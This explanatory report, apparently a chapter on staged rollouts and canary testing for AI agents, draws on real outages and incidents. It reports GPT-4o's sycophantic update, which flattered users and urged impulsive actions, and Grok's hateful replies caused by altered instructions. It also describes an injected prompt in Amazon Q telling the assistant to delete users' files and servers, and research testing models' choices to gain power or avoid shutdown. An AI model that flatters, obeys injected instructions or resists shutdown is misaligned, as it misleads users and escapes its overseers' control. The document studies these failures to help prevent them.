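This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Many employees were using a build for testing new features, and an internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to the display of reasoning also suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. They took more than a week to find the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug with the newer model Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

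On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

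The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look general and inconsistent. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first could not tell them from normal variation in feedback. A canary would have helped by letting Anthropic compare users with and without each change in the same week. It would have been less certain to expose the caching bug, because it would have needed to include users who returned to sessions left idle for over an hour, and someone would have had to examine those sessions separately.

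Anthropic has since tightened its rules so that more of its staff will use the exact public build, and it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. Engineers will restrict instructions written for one model to that model. Any change that could trade off against intelligence will also get a "soak period", Anthropic's term for bake time, and a gradual rollout. That last rule only works if somebody recognises beforehand that a change could affect intelligence. The caching change was meant to save money and time, and the engineers who made it might well have classed it as safe.

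Users also wanted to know when the harness changes. InfoQ quotes a commenter who objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with an older system prompt and then changed the prompt without telling anyone. The objection is fair, because a score for a model inside a harness applies only to that combination.

### Staged code, unstaged data

Google and Cloudflare were both releasing code in careful stages when they suffered worldwide outages in 2025. In each case, the trigger was a change to data or configuration, which the company released through a faster process.

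*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google customer Ventrata, reprints Google's report on the outage of 12 June. A program called Service Control checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region has its own copy and its own database, but Google copies policy data between the databases almost instantly because quotas apply worldwide. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check and released the code region by region. The code could not handle blank fields, but it did not run during the rollout because only a new kind of policy could trigger it. Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields was added. It reached every region within seconds and crashed Service Control everywhere.

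Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and used an off switch, built in as a precaution, to disable the new check everywhere within 40 minutes. The largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded a database. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists the affected products, including the service through which customers use Google's Gemini models. A bad row in a quota table could therefore stop an AI agent even if its model and harness were working correctly.

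Google says it would have caught the fault in staging if it had put the new check behind a feature flag, a switch that turns on a feature for a few projects at a time. That is true only if a policy with blank fields had turned up while the check was on for just a few projects. Otherwise engineers would have seen no problem, turned the check on everywhere, and had the same outage later. Google's promise to spread global data in increments, with time to detect problems, deals with the cause more directly. It applies even where the business wants every region to have the data at once.

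Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a more confusing failure on 18 November. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a visitor is a bot. The model relies on a file of traits to consider, and Cloudflare generated a new version every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers were changing access permissions in the database that produced the file, which made a query return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past a limit of 200, and the software that routes traffic stopped with an error.

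The engineers were making the database change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. But every five minutes the entire network received a new file, which was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster had run the query. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again. The gradual change had made the fault harder to diagnose, and the engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Customers on an older version of the routing software saw no errors, but the model gave every visitor the score of a bot, so sites that blocked bots also blocked real people.

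Cloudflare had not finished its repairs when it failed again on 5 December. To protect customers against a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites, it had to increase the memory it uses to inspect incoming requests. It released that change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so engineers turned the tool off through a configuration system that updates every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it had used this off switch many times, but never on this type of rule, and that doing so triggered a bug that had been in the older routing software for years. Sites accounting for 28 percent of its web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

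The engineers had staged the change that looked risky but sent out the one that seemed irrelevant to customers without staging it. An inventory helps prevent this mistake if it sets a staging rule for each release channel, so that nobody has to judge whether a particular change is harmless. It also needs a row for the off switch, which can change a fleet's behaviour faster than anything else on the list.

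Two weeks later Cloudflare announced a plan to treat configuration like code, and it declared the work complete on 1 May 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). Its new system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it progressively, monitors the results and automatically reverses the change if they are bad. Servers that receive an unreadable file now keep using the previous one. Cloudflare says the system would now catch the November fault after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. It also says that its internal configuration changes no longer spread instantly "in most cases", which means that some still do.

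The repair programme caused an outage of its own on 20 February 2026. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new automatic task that was meant to replace a risky manual process for removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Because its query was missing a value, the task received a list of all customers' blocks instead of only those awaiting removal, and began deleting them. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes. The rest were saved because the task ran slowly enough for people to notice the failures and for an engineer to stop it. The change was gradual, but it was not a staged rollout because no automatic check ran between deletions.

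### Instructions that came in by another route

An unexpected change to an agent's instructions can be harder to spot than a crash. xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, someone altered Grok's prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic, according to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat. Cheddar reported that the change had bypassed xAI's code review. xAI set up round-the-clock monitoring, began publishing Grok's system prompts, and promised that employees would no longer be able to edit the prompt without review.

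Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update on the night of 7 July, to code that runs before Grok's own, accidentally restored a set of old instructions. They were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI removed instructions and tested the results to identify the lines responsible. These included an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which tended to make its replies to hateful posts hateful too.

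The software developer Willison noticed that another of the lines xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts, so the published files can't have contained every instruction that reached the model. xAI had added controls on prompt edits in May, but in July the instructions arrived through a code update. An operator can look for such gaps by recording the complete text the model receives in production and comparing it with the text the operator thinks it is sending.

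The list of people who can change an agent may also include outsiders. In July 2025 an attacker added malicious code to the public source files of Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token had overly broad permissions, and that the release process automatically included the attacker's code in version 1.84.0. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the code contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete the user's files, cloud storage and servers. None of AWS's release checks kept the code out, but a syntax error stopped it from running. AWS withdrew and replaced the version.

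The files an agent works on can also change its behaviour. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw that let a malicious project folder run commands through Amazon Q's plugins if the user opened the folder and agreed to trust it. Such an attack affects one user at a time, unless many users open the same project.

### What pinning a version freezes

Operators can block some of these channels by version pinning, which means requesting an exact version of a component rather than the newest. Companies that sell access to models commonly give each version a dated or numbered name. A customer that requests this name keeps getting the same weights, whereas a general name may return a different model next month. Pinning lets the operator decide when to switch versions, so it can stage the change across its fleet.

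But pinning the model doesn't pin the rest of the agent. Someone who selected Opus 4.6 in Claude Code throughout March and April 2026 kept the same model but still went through all three changes. A company that used Opus 4.6 through the API with its own harness avoided them, but it would still have been exposed to any changes in Anthropic's serving code and safety filters, which customers can't pin. Similarly, CrowdStrike customers who kept the sensor a version behind still received the faulty file.

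An operator with its own harness can pin much more. It can store the model name, system prompt, settings, tool definitions and software libraries under one version number and release them only as a set. It then knows exactly what differs between a canary and the rest of the fleet. Some things, such as prices and stock levels, have to stay unpinned because an agent with last month's figures would be useless. Pinning also preserves faults. AWS had to ask customers to remove Amazon Q 1.84.0 because the attacker's code remained in existing installations.

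Pinning lasts only as long as the vendor keeps the old version running. Each model takes up expensive computers, so vendors retire old models, normally after giving notice. After the retirement date, requests that use the old model's name fail or go to a different model. An operator can move to a successor in stages before that date, but can't roll back to the old model afterwards. All customers of a model usually have the same deadline, and those that put off the work may all switch in the same few days with little testing. Operators that run downloadable models on their own computers don't have this deadline, but they have to maintain the serving code themselves.

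A new model usually requires changes to the harness too. Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before releasing the model, and introduced the harmful length limit as part of that work. Operators would therefore benefit from starting to test a new model as soon as it is available, while they can still compare it with the old one in real use and switch back.

### An inventory for a customer-service agent

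Suppose a furniture retailer has an agent that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds of up to $200. The retailer built the harness and uses a pinned model through a vendor's API. Its software team stages every release, but the staged releases fully cover only two of the ten channels in the inventory: the system prompt and the handling of context and cache. They also cover the model weights, but only until the vendor retires the model. The returns policy is probably the most urgent gap, since a typo there could make every copy of the agent issue refunds by mistake.

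| Channel | Who can change it | Time to reach all copies | Staged now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (pinned) | Retailer, until the vendor retires the model | Set by the retailer | Yes, but no way back after retirement |
| System prompt | Retailer's software team | Set by the retailer | Yes |
| Default reasoning effort | Any manager with access to the settings page | Next conversation | No |
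| Context and cache handling | Retailer's software team | Set by the retailer | Yes |
| Refund tool and its definition | Payments company | Seconds | No |
| Safety filters | Model vendor | Unknown | Unknown |
| Routing to a cheaper model at busy times | Operations staff | Minutes | No |
| Serving code | Model vendor | Unknown | Unknown |
| Returns policy and price list | About 30 shop and legal staff | Seconds | No |
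| Notes on past customers, shared by all copies | The agents, and indirectly any customer | Next conversation | No |

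## Choosing who gets the update first, how many and for how long

Once the furniture retailer knows which channels it controls, it can decide how to release a change through each. Suppose it has rewritten its agent's system prompt. It has to choose which customers will talk to the new version first, how many conversations to wait for, and when to give it to everyone. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have published their rules for such decisions in ordinary software, and most of these also suit agents.

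### The standard procedure

A staged release usually starts inside the company. *Deployment strategies*, a guide to releasing software on Microsoft Azure, gives a typical order of groups, or rings: the company's own staff, early adopters, a broad group of customers, and finally everyone. The vendor decides in advance what criteria a release must meet to move to the next ring. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* applies the stages to configuration as well as code. CrowdStrike did not stage its configuration updates this way before its outage.

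Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large services, says the canary should run at the same time as the control, which is the rest of the service. Comparing the whole service before and after a release is risky because usage changes from day to day. After a Monday release, for example, engineers would be comparing a working day with a weekend.

The chapter recommends a very small first stage, where engineers look only for obvious problems such as crashes and failed requests. Larger, later stages can reveal subtler ones. In Google's example, a faulty version that fails on 20 percent of requests and handles 5 percent of the traffic adds only 1 percentage point to the overall error rate, so engineers have to measure the canary separately to see the problem clearly. Google also strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can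 affect each other's results.

Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* says to measure bake time in hours and days rather than minutes. The wait gives people in different regions and with different tasks time to use the new version normally. If a measurement crosses a set limit during the wait, software stops the rollout and restores the old version.

There is little public evidence on how many incidents these measures prevent. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Waze was assessing its own practice, and some of the remaining three quarters presumably had nothing to do with a release.

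### Amazon's schedule

The most detailed published schedule is in Clare Liguori's 2020 article on "hands-off" deployment. Liguori is an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and AWS (2021) reprinted the article in its comments to a US standards agency. AWS divides its cloud into geographic regions, and each region into several zones meant to fail separately. A change first passes a code review and tests in several trial environments. It then goes to customers in waves. Each wave begins with "one box", such as a single server, that typically handles at most 10 percent of the requests in its region or zone.

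| Stage in the sample schedule | Who gets the change | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start of each wave | One box per region or zone | 1 hour |
| Wave 1 | One region with few requests | 12 hours |
| Wave 2 | One region with many requests | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 3 | Three regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 4 | Up to 12 regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 5 | All remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

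These waits add up to little more than a day, but a typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. The schedule includes further waits within each wave, and AWS doesn't start deployments at night or at weekends, when engineers are slower to respond, and many teams also avoid Fridays. An alarm during the wait triggers an automatic rollback. Teams can shorten the waits for an urgent fix, but only after senior engineers have examined it.

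The first wave goes to a quiet region, which limits the damage from the first real use of the change. The second goes to a busy region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code.

AWS also avoids changing several zones of one region at once, because customers often keep copies of their systems in different zones so that one can take over if another fails. Brooker (2022), another AWS engineer, points out in the personal essay *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* that a deployment can span such divisions and make the copies fail together. Operators of agents should likewise keep an agent and the agent that checks its work in different rings.

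### Additional rules for agents

Some agents rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools as they learn from their work. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a procedure for deciding which of these changes to keep. An update passes through four states:

1. As a *candidate*, it is frozen, so nobody can adjust it to suit the coming tests.
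2. It becomes *audit-passed* if it succeeds on fresh test tasks and meets mandatory rules, such as limits on which tools it may use.
3. As a *canary*, it handles real work within set bounds.
4. It becomes *committed*, meaning permanent, if the canary meets criteria fixed beforehand.

In the third state, an operator can limit the share of traffic and also the tools an agent may use, how many times it may use them, the data it may read and the money it may spend. For an agent that only summarises documents, limiting the new version to a small share of traffic may be enough. For one that changes records, Lonkar suggests that a person approve each action or that the new version run in shadow mode, where it receives real requests but its actions have no effect.

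The agent must not modify itself during its canary, because the operator would then be observing a different version from the one that passed the audit. The operator has to treat each modified version as a new candidate, or use a separately justified method for agents that learn continuously. This rule affects ordinary agents too. The retailer's agents share notes on past customers, so the retailer would have to stop them from adding notes during a canary, or give the canary its own copy of the notes and accept that the copy will change.

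An audit has to show a worthwhile improvement on at least one main goal and no serious loss on any protected ability. Lonkar compares the protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version, rather than the latest one, to guard against slow decline. Suppose the operator tolerates a loss of 1 percentage point at each update. If it compares each update with the one before, an ability could fall 20 points over 20 updates without any update failing the test. With a fixed reference, the total loss stays within 1 point. The operator can replace the reference, but it has to test the new one against the old, and any loss it tolerates there adds to the total.

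An agent that proposes enough updates will eventually have a bad one accepted by chance. The procedure therefore divides a total allowed chance of error, for example 5 percent, among all the updates the agent will ever propose, with a smaller share for each later update. It also checks the automatic grader against a more trusted score, such as human judgement, because an update may change the agent's style in a way that raises the grader's scores without improving the work.

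In a simulation with invented scores, the grader overrated every update by 0.25 on its main goal. Without the check, at least one harmful update got through in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, and with it none did. This result follows almost directly from the chosen numbers, because the harmful updates lowered performance by 0.10 and the grader therefore scored them as improvements of 0.15, well above the required 0.05. Lonkar has not tried the procedure on a real agent, and it could be expensive. For an update that beats the thresholds on two measures by 0.10 each, the paper's conservative formula requires about 16,000 audit tasks and 62,000 trusted comparisons for each measure, with the margin divided equally between the two kinds of error. Few operators could pay people to make that many comparisons for every update.

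Robots raise a further problem, because a safety certificate may cover only one exact version. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot an identity code calculated from the names of its skills, its policies and several other fixed features, but not from the skills' version numbers. A new version of "grasp" can then go through a shadow run, a canary and promotion without changing the code. The code stayed the same in all 100 canary runs on a simulated robot arm. The robot's behaviour may still change, for example if the new "grasp" squeezes harder than the old one, so whoever relies on the certificate still needs a record of the skill versions in use.

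### How many sessions a canary needs

If each session (one conversation or task) fails independently with probability p, the chance that n sessions all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So if a canary completes n sessions without a failure, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 sessions, that limit is about 1 percent.

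AWS sets minimum numbers of requests as well as minimum waits, and gives 100 requests of one kind as an example. That many requests is a reasonable check that customers have used the new code, but far too few to find rare faults, because 100 successes rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent.

Now take a fleet that handles 10 million sessions a day, with 1 percent of them in the canary. The canary completes 100,000 sessions a day:

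| Sessions the fault affects | Sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time in a 1% canary | Failures a day if the whole fleet has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | A few seconds | 5 million |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 minutes | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days | 10 |

A fault that crashes almost every machine, like CrowdStrike's, shows up on the first few machines updated. A fault that affects 1 in 100,000 sessions occurs on average once a day in this canary, but the chance of seeing it at least once on the first day is only 63 percent (1 − 1/e). An operator that waits a single day therefore has a 37 percent chance of sending the fault to the next ring unseen.

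A larger canary reveals the fault sooner. With 5 percent of the fleet, this takes 14 hours instead of three days. A 95 percent chance of seeing the fault corresponds to about three expected failures whatever the canary's size. The larger canary does more harm only between the first failure and the moment the operator stops the rollout, so its safe size depends on how quickly the operator can react and how bad a single failure would be.

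These sums assume that one failure is enough to give the fault away. Often it isn't, because the old version sometimes fails in the same way, and the operator has to notice that failures have become more frequent. Suppose the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000. The operator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With two groups of equal size, the standard approximation for the number of sessions in each is

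n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for 5 and 80 percent. The result is about 1.9 million sessions per group, or 19 days. If the operator uses the whole of the remaining fleet as its control, it knows the old failure rate almost exactly and needs only about 0.9 million canary sessions, or nine days.

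Even nine days is too long for many operators. Google notes that a team that releases daily can't run week-long canaries one at a time. With 19-day canaries, an operator could release about 19 changes a year. Most operators will therefore release some changes without knowing whether those changes have doubled the rate of a rare failure.

Running the comparison every morning and acting on the first alarming result makes a false alarm more likely. The chance of at least one rises from 5 percent with a single look to roughly 20 percent with 19 daily looks at the accumulating data. Lonkar recommends either a statistical method designed for repeated looks or a fixed operational limit, such as stopping after a certain number of policy violations.

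### When the sums are wrong

All these numbers are valid only if the canary's sessions are a fair and independent sample of what the fleet will do. The sessions often aren't, and running more of the same kind does not correct this.

The people in the canary may differ from everyone else. A company's own staff know the product well, and early adopters volunteer because they like new features. If only customers with an old accounting system can trigger a fault, and none of them volunteers, the fault won't appear even in a million sessions. Choosing customers at random helps, but a small random canary can still miss a small group. The operator can deliberately include some customers of every important kind. For agents, that means customers whose tasks differ in tools, language and length. Microsoft tries to make usage in Azure's canary regions resemble usage in its public regions.

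Sessions from one customer also resemble one another. Suppose 1,000 customers supply 100 canary sessions each, and the correlation between the results of two sessions from the same customer is 0.1. By the formula for correlated forecasters, the 100,000 sessions are equivalent to 100,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 9,200 independent ones, so a comparison that would take nine days with independent sessions takes more than three months. If a fault depends entirely on how a customer has set up the agent, only the number of customers matters. A clean result from 1,000 randomly chosen customers then shows only that the fault affects fewer than about 0.3 percent of all customers.

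Long tasks cause a different error. If an agent needs 12 hours for a task and the bake time is 24 hours, tasks that began in the last 12 hours won't have finished. A task that takes two days won't appear in the results, and such tasks may be the hardest. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes, such as encoding a video. Agents' tasks vary a lot in length, so the operator should follow a group of tasks that began at the same time until nearly all of them have ended. Otherwise, the quick successes will arrive first and make the new version look better than it is.

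The event that triggers a fault may also not occur during the wait. Brooker observes that time alone rarely sets off a fault, because the system usually has to do some work first. Counting requests seems better than counting hours, but it can still miss the trigger, because people use software differently at different times and engineers may not know in advance which requests matter. A bookkeeping agent could pass a two-week canary and then fail at the end of the tax year. Some performance faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary at a quiet hour would miss them. Other faults depend on how much of the fleet has the change, so a small canary cannot reproduce them.

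An aircraft fault from 2025 shows how rare a trigger can be. On 30 October, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots, injuring people on board. Airbus announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive that named a malfunction in one of the flight-control computers as a possible contributing factor. The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft, most of which needed only a return to an earlier version of the software.

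Suppose that such an event happens once in 10 million flights. This rate is invented, but it is plausible for a fault that thousands of aircraft can carry with hardly any sign of it. If each aircraft makes four or five flights a day, a canary of 60 aircraft makes about 100,000 flights a year and has about a 1 percent chance of experiencing the event in that time. The canary would almost certainly have completed any practical bake time without a problem, even though the full fleet would experience the event about once a year.

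A better way to find such a fault is to create the trigger on purpose, for example by corrupting the data in a laboratory. Microsoft similarly injects faults into Azure's canary regions from time to time. An agent's operator could make a tool return damaged data, move the date forward to the end of the tax year, or leave a session idle for an hour. These tests find only faults whose triggers somebody has thought of.

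### Forecasting what the canary will not see

For a few known kinds of bad behaviour, researchers can estimate the risk of failures that have not happened yet. A model's answers are partly random, so a request that got a safe answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. Estimating the probability of a harmful answer to that request is more informative than checking a single answer, because the probability can rise from one in a billion to one in a thousand before anyone sees a failure.

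Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict how likely the most dangerous request in a large deployment is to produce the bad behaviour, based on a much smaller sample. They measure the probability for each request in the sample, take the ten highest, and fit a line to show how the worst probability grows with the number of requests. The line relates the logarithm of the number of requests to −log(−log p), where p is the probability for one request. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of data.

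Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is about 0.002 for 10,000 requests, 0.017 for 100,000 and 0.065 for a million. The method can therefore predict that some request at full scale will produce the behaviour fairly often, even if the model never misbehaved in the sample.

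The researchers tested this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

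Another test more closely resembles a fleet whose customers write their own instructions. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and asked a model multiple-choice questions on matters such as whether to gain power or avoid being switched off. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when an operator would most need a forecast. Answers to such questions may also differ from what an agent does with real tools.

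The method depends heavily on ten data points and assumes that future requests will resemble the sample, which fails if attackers adapt or customers find new uses. The researchers tested it on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the sample, but a fleet with 10 million sessions a day soon exceeds that. In most tests, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer would have required very many samples.

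*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. The method alters the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, collects that version's answers, and uses another model to judge which are harmful. Each harmful answer is weighted by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the less safe version. If the less safe version gives an answer 100 times as often as the original does, the answer counts for one-hundredth. The average of these weights estimates the original model's failure rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeating the request to the original model, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

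Their results also show that a single answer can be misleading. They gave 313 harmful requests to a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. It complied with 1.6 percent of them when it gave its single most predictable answer, but with 74 percent at least once when it gave 10,000 random answers to each. Rewording had an even larger effect. For one request to another model, Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated probability of compliance from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An operator that tests only one wording of each request may therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

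Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case among requests they had held back, and the predictions were close. But the held-back set was only about twice the size of the sample and consisted of other rewordings of the same originals, whereas a real fleet would receive requests on new subjects.

An operator could use these methods alongside a canary by recording the canary's requests, running them many times through the old and new versions without letting either act, and comparing the estimated probabilities of a particular bad behaviour. This could reveal a doubling of that probability long before 1.9 million sessions had passed. But somebody has to specify the behaviour in advance and have a reliable way to recognise it. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering, whereas agents work through many steps. Their method also requires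 access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an API would have to rely on the vendor to run it.

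## Deciding what to measure in the canary

A canary reveals a fault only if the fault changes something the operator measures. An operator could have spotted CrowdStrike's fault by counting the machines that stopped responding, but an agent with a bad update usually replies at normal speed, closes the ticket and returns no error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) contrasts agents with ordinary programs, which raise an error at the point of failure. An agent's bad decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, and some agents fail without any visible error.

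OpenAI and Anthropic both normally try changes on small groups first, but in 2025 each still released faults that took days or weeks to recognise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI updated its default model, GPT-4o. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

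The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model learns to produce more of what scores well. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

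Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test questions, generally looked good before the release, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, also went well. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, a step it calls a "vibe check", and some of them felt its behaviour was slightly off.

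Accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In either case, OpenAI gave good user metrics more weight than its experts' unease.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

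The late March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March update was one of them. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. A comparison with that version alone would therefore have understated how far the model had drifted. Lonkar's fixed reference version guards against this kind of slow decline.

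### Why ratings cannot reveal flattery

OpenAI's A/B test measured thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people like flattery, making the model more flattering improves all of these results, even though the flattery is the fault. A larger canary would only have made OpenAI more confident in the release. The thumbs ratings were also used in training, so the test partly measured what the model had been trained to maximise.

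Experiments support the assumption that people like flattery from an AI. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 804 people read an AI's answer to an invented personal conflict, and 800 others discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Some got a model that took their side, and others got one that did not. In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. Those who got the flattering model also became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, by 28 percent in the first experiment and 10 percent in the second. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

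Users complained within days about a version that the test group had liked. An average can hide a minority who strongly dislike a change, and flattery may please users at first but irritate them later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, attributes the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight. Once everyone had the update, critics could also test it publicly. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

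That joke is a better test than a rating because the right answer is known in advance. Cheng and colleagues built a larger test on the same principle, using 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to have behaved badly. In 51 percent of cases, on average, the 11 models they tested told the poster that they had not behaved badly. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, three years before OpenAI's update.

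The canary was probably also large enough. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. If software could reliably recognise such conversations, a canary and a control group of about 27,000 users each would have an 80 percent chance of revealing a doubling of that rate, by the approximation used above for rare failures. But in April 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

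OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which users could volunteer to give early feedback. Letting behaviour problems block a launch is the most useful of these changes, because the testers had already noticed something. The alpha phase may help less, because it relies on volunteers.

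### Three faults in serving Claude

The faults at Anthropic lay in the serving code and its configuration. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long conversations | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing from 4 September |
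| Wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| New code for choosing words triggered a latent fault in a compiler | 26 August | Sometimes dropped the most probable next word; confirmed in Haiku 3.5 | Rollbacks from 4 September |

The routing fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the change sent many more short conversations to the wrong servers. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too,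 while other users saw nothing wrong.

In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for an error related to the compiler bug. Its engineers removed the workaround the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed the deeper bug, which the workaround had been masking. Whether the bug appeared depended on how many requests a server was processing together, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

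Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and small canary groups, but its evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a task can still succeed after a bad step. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints looked like random variation.

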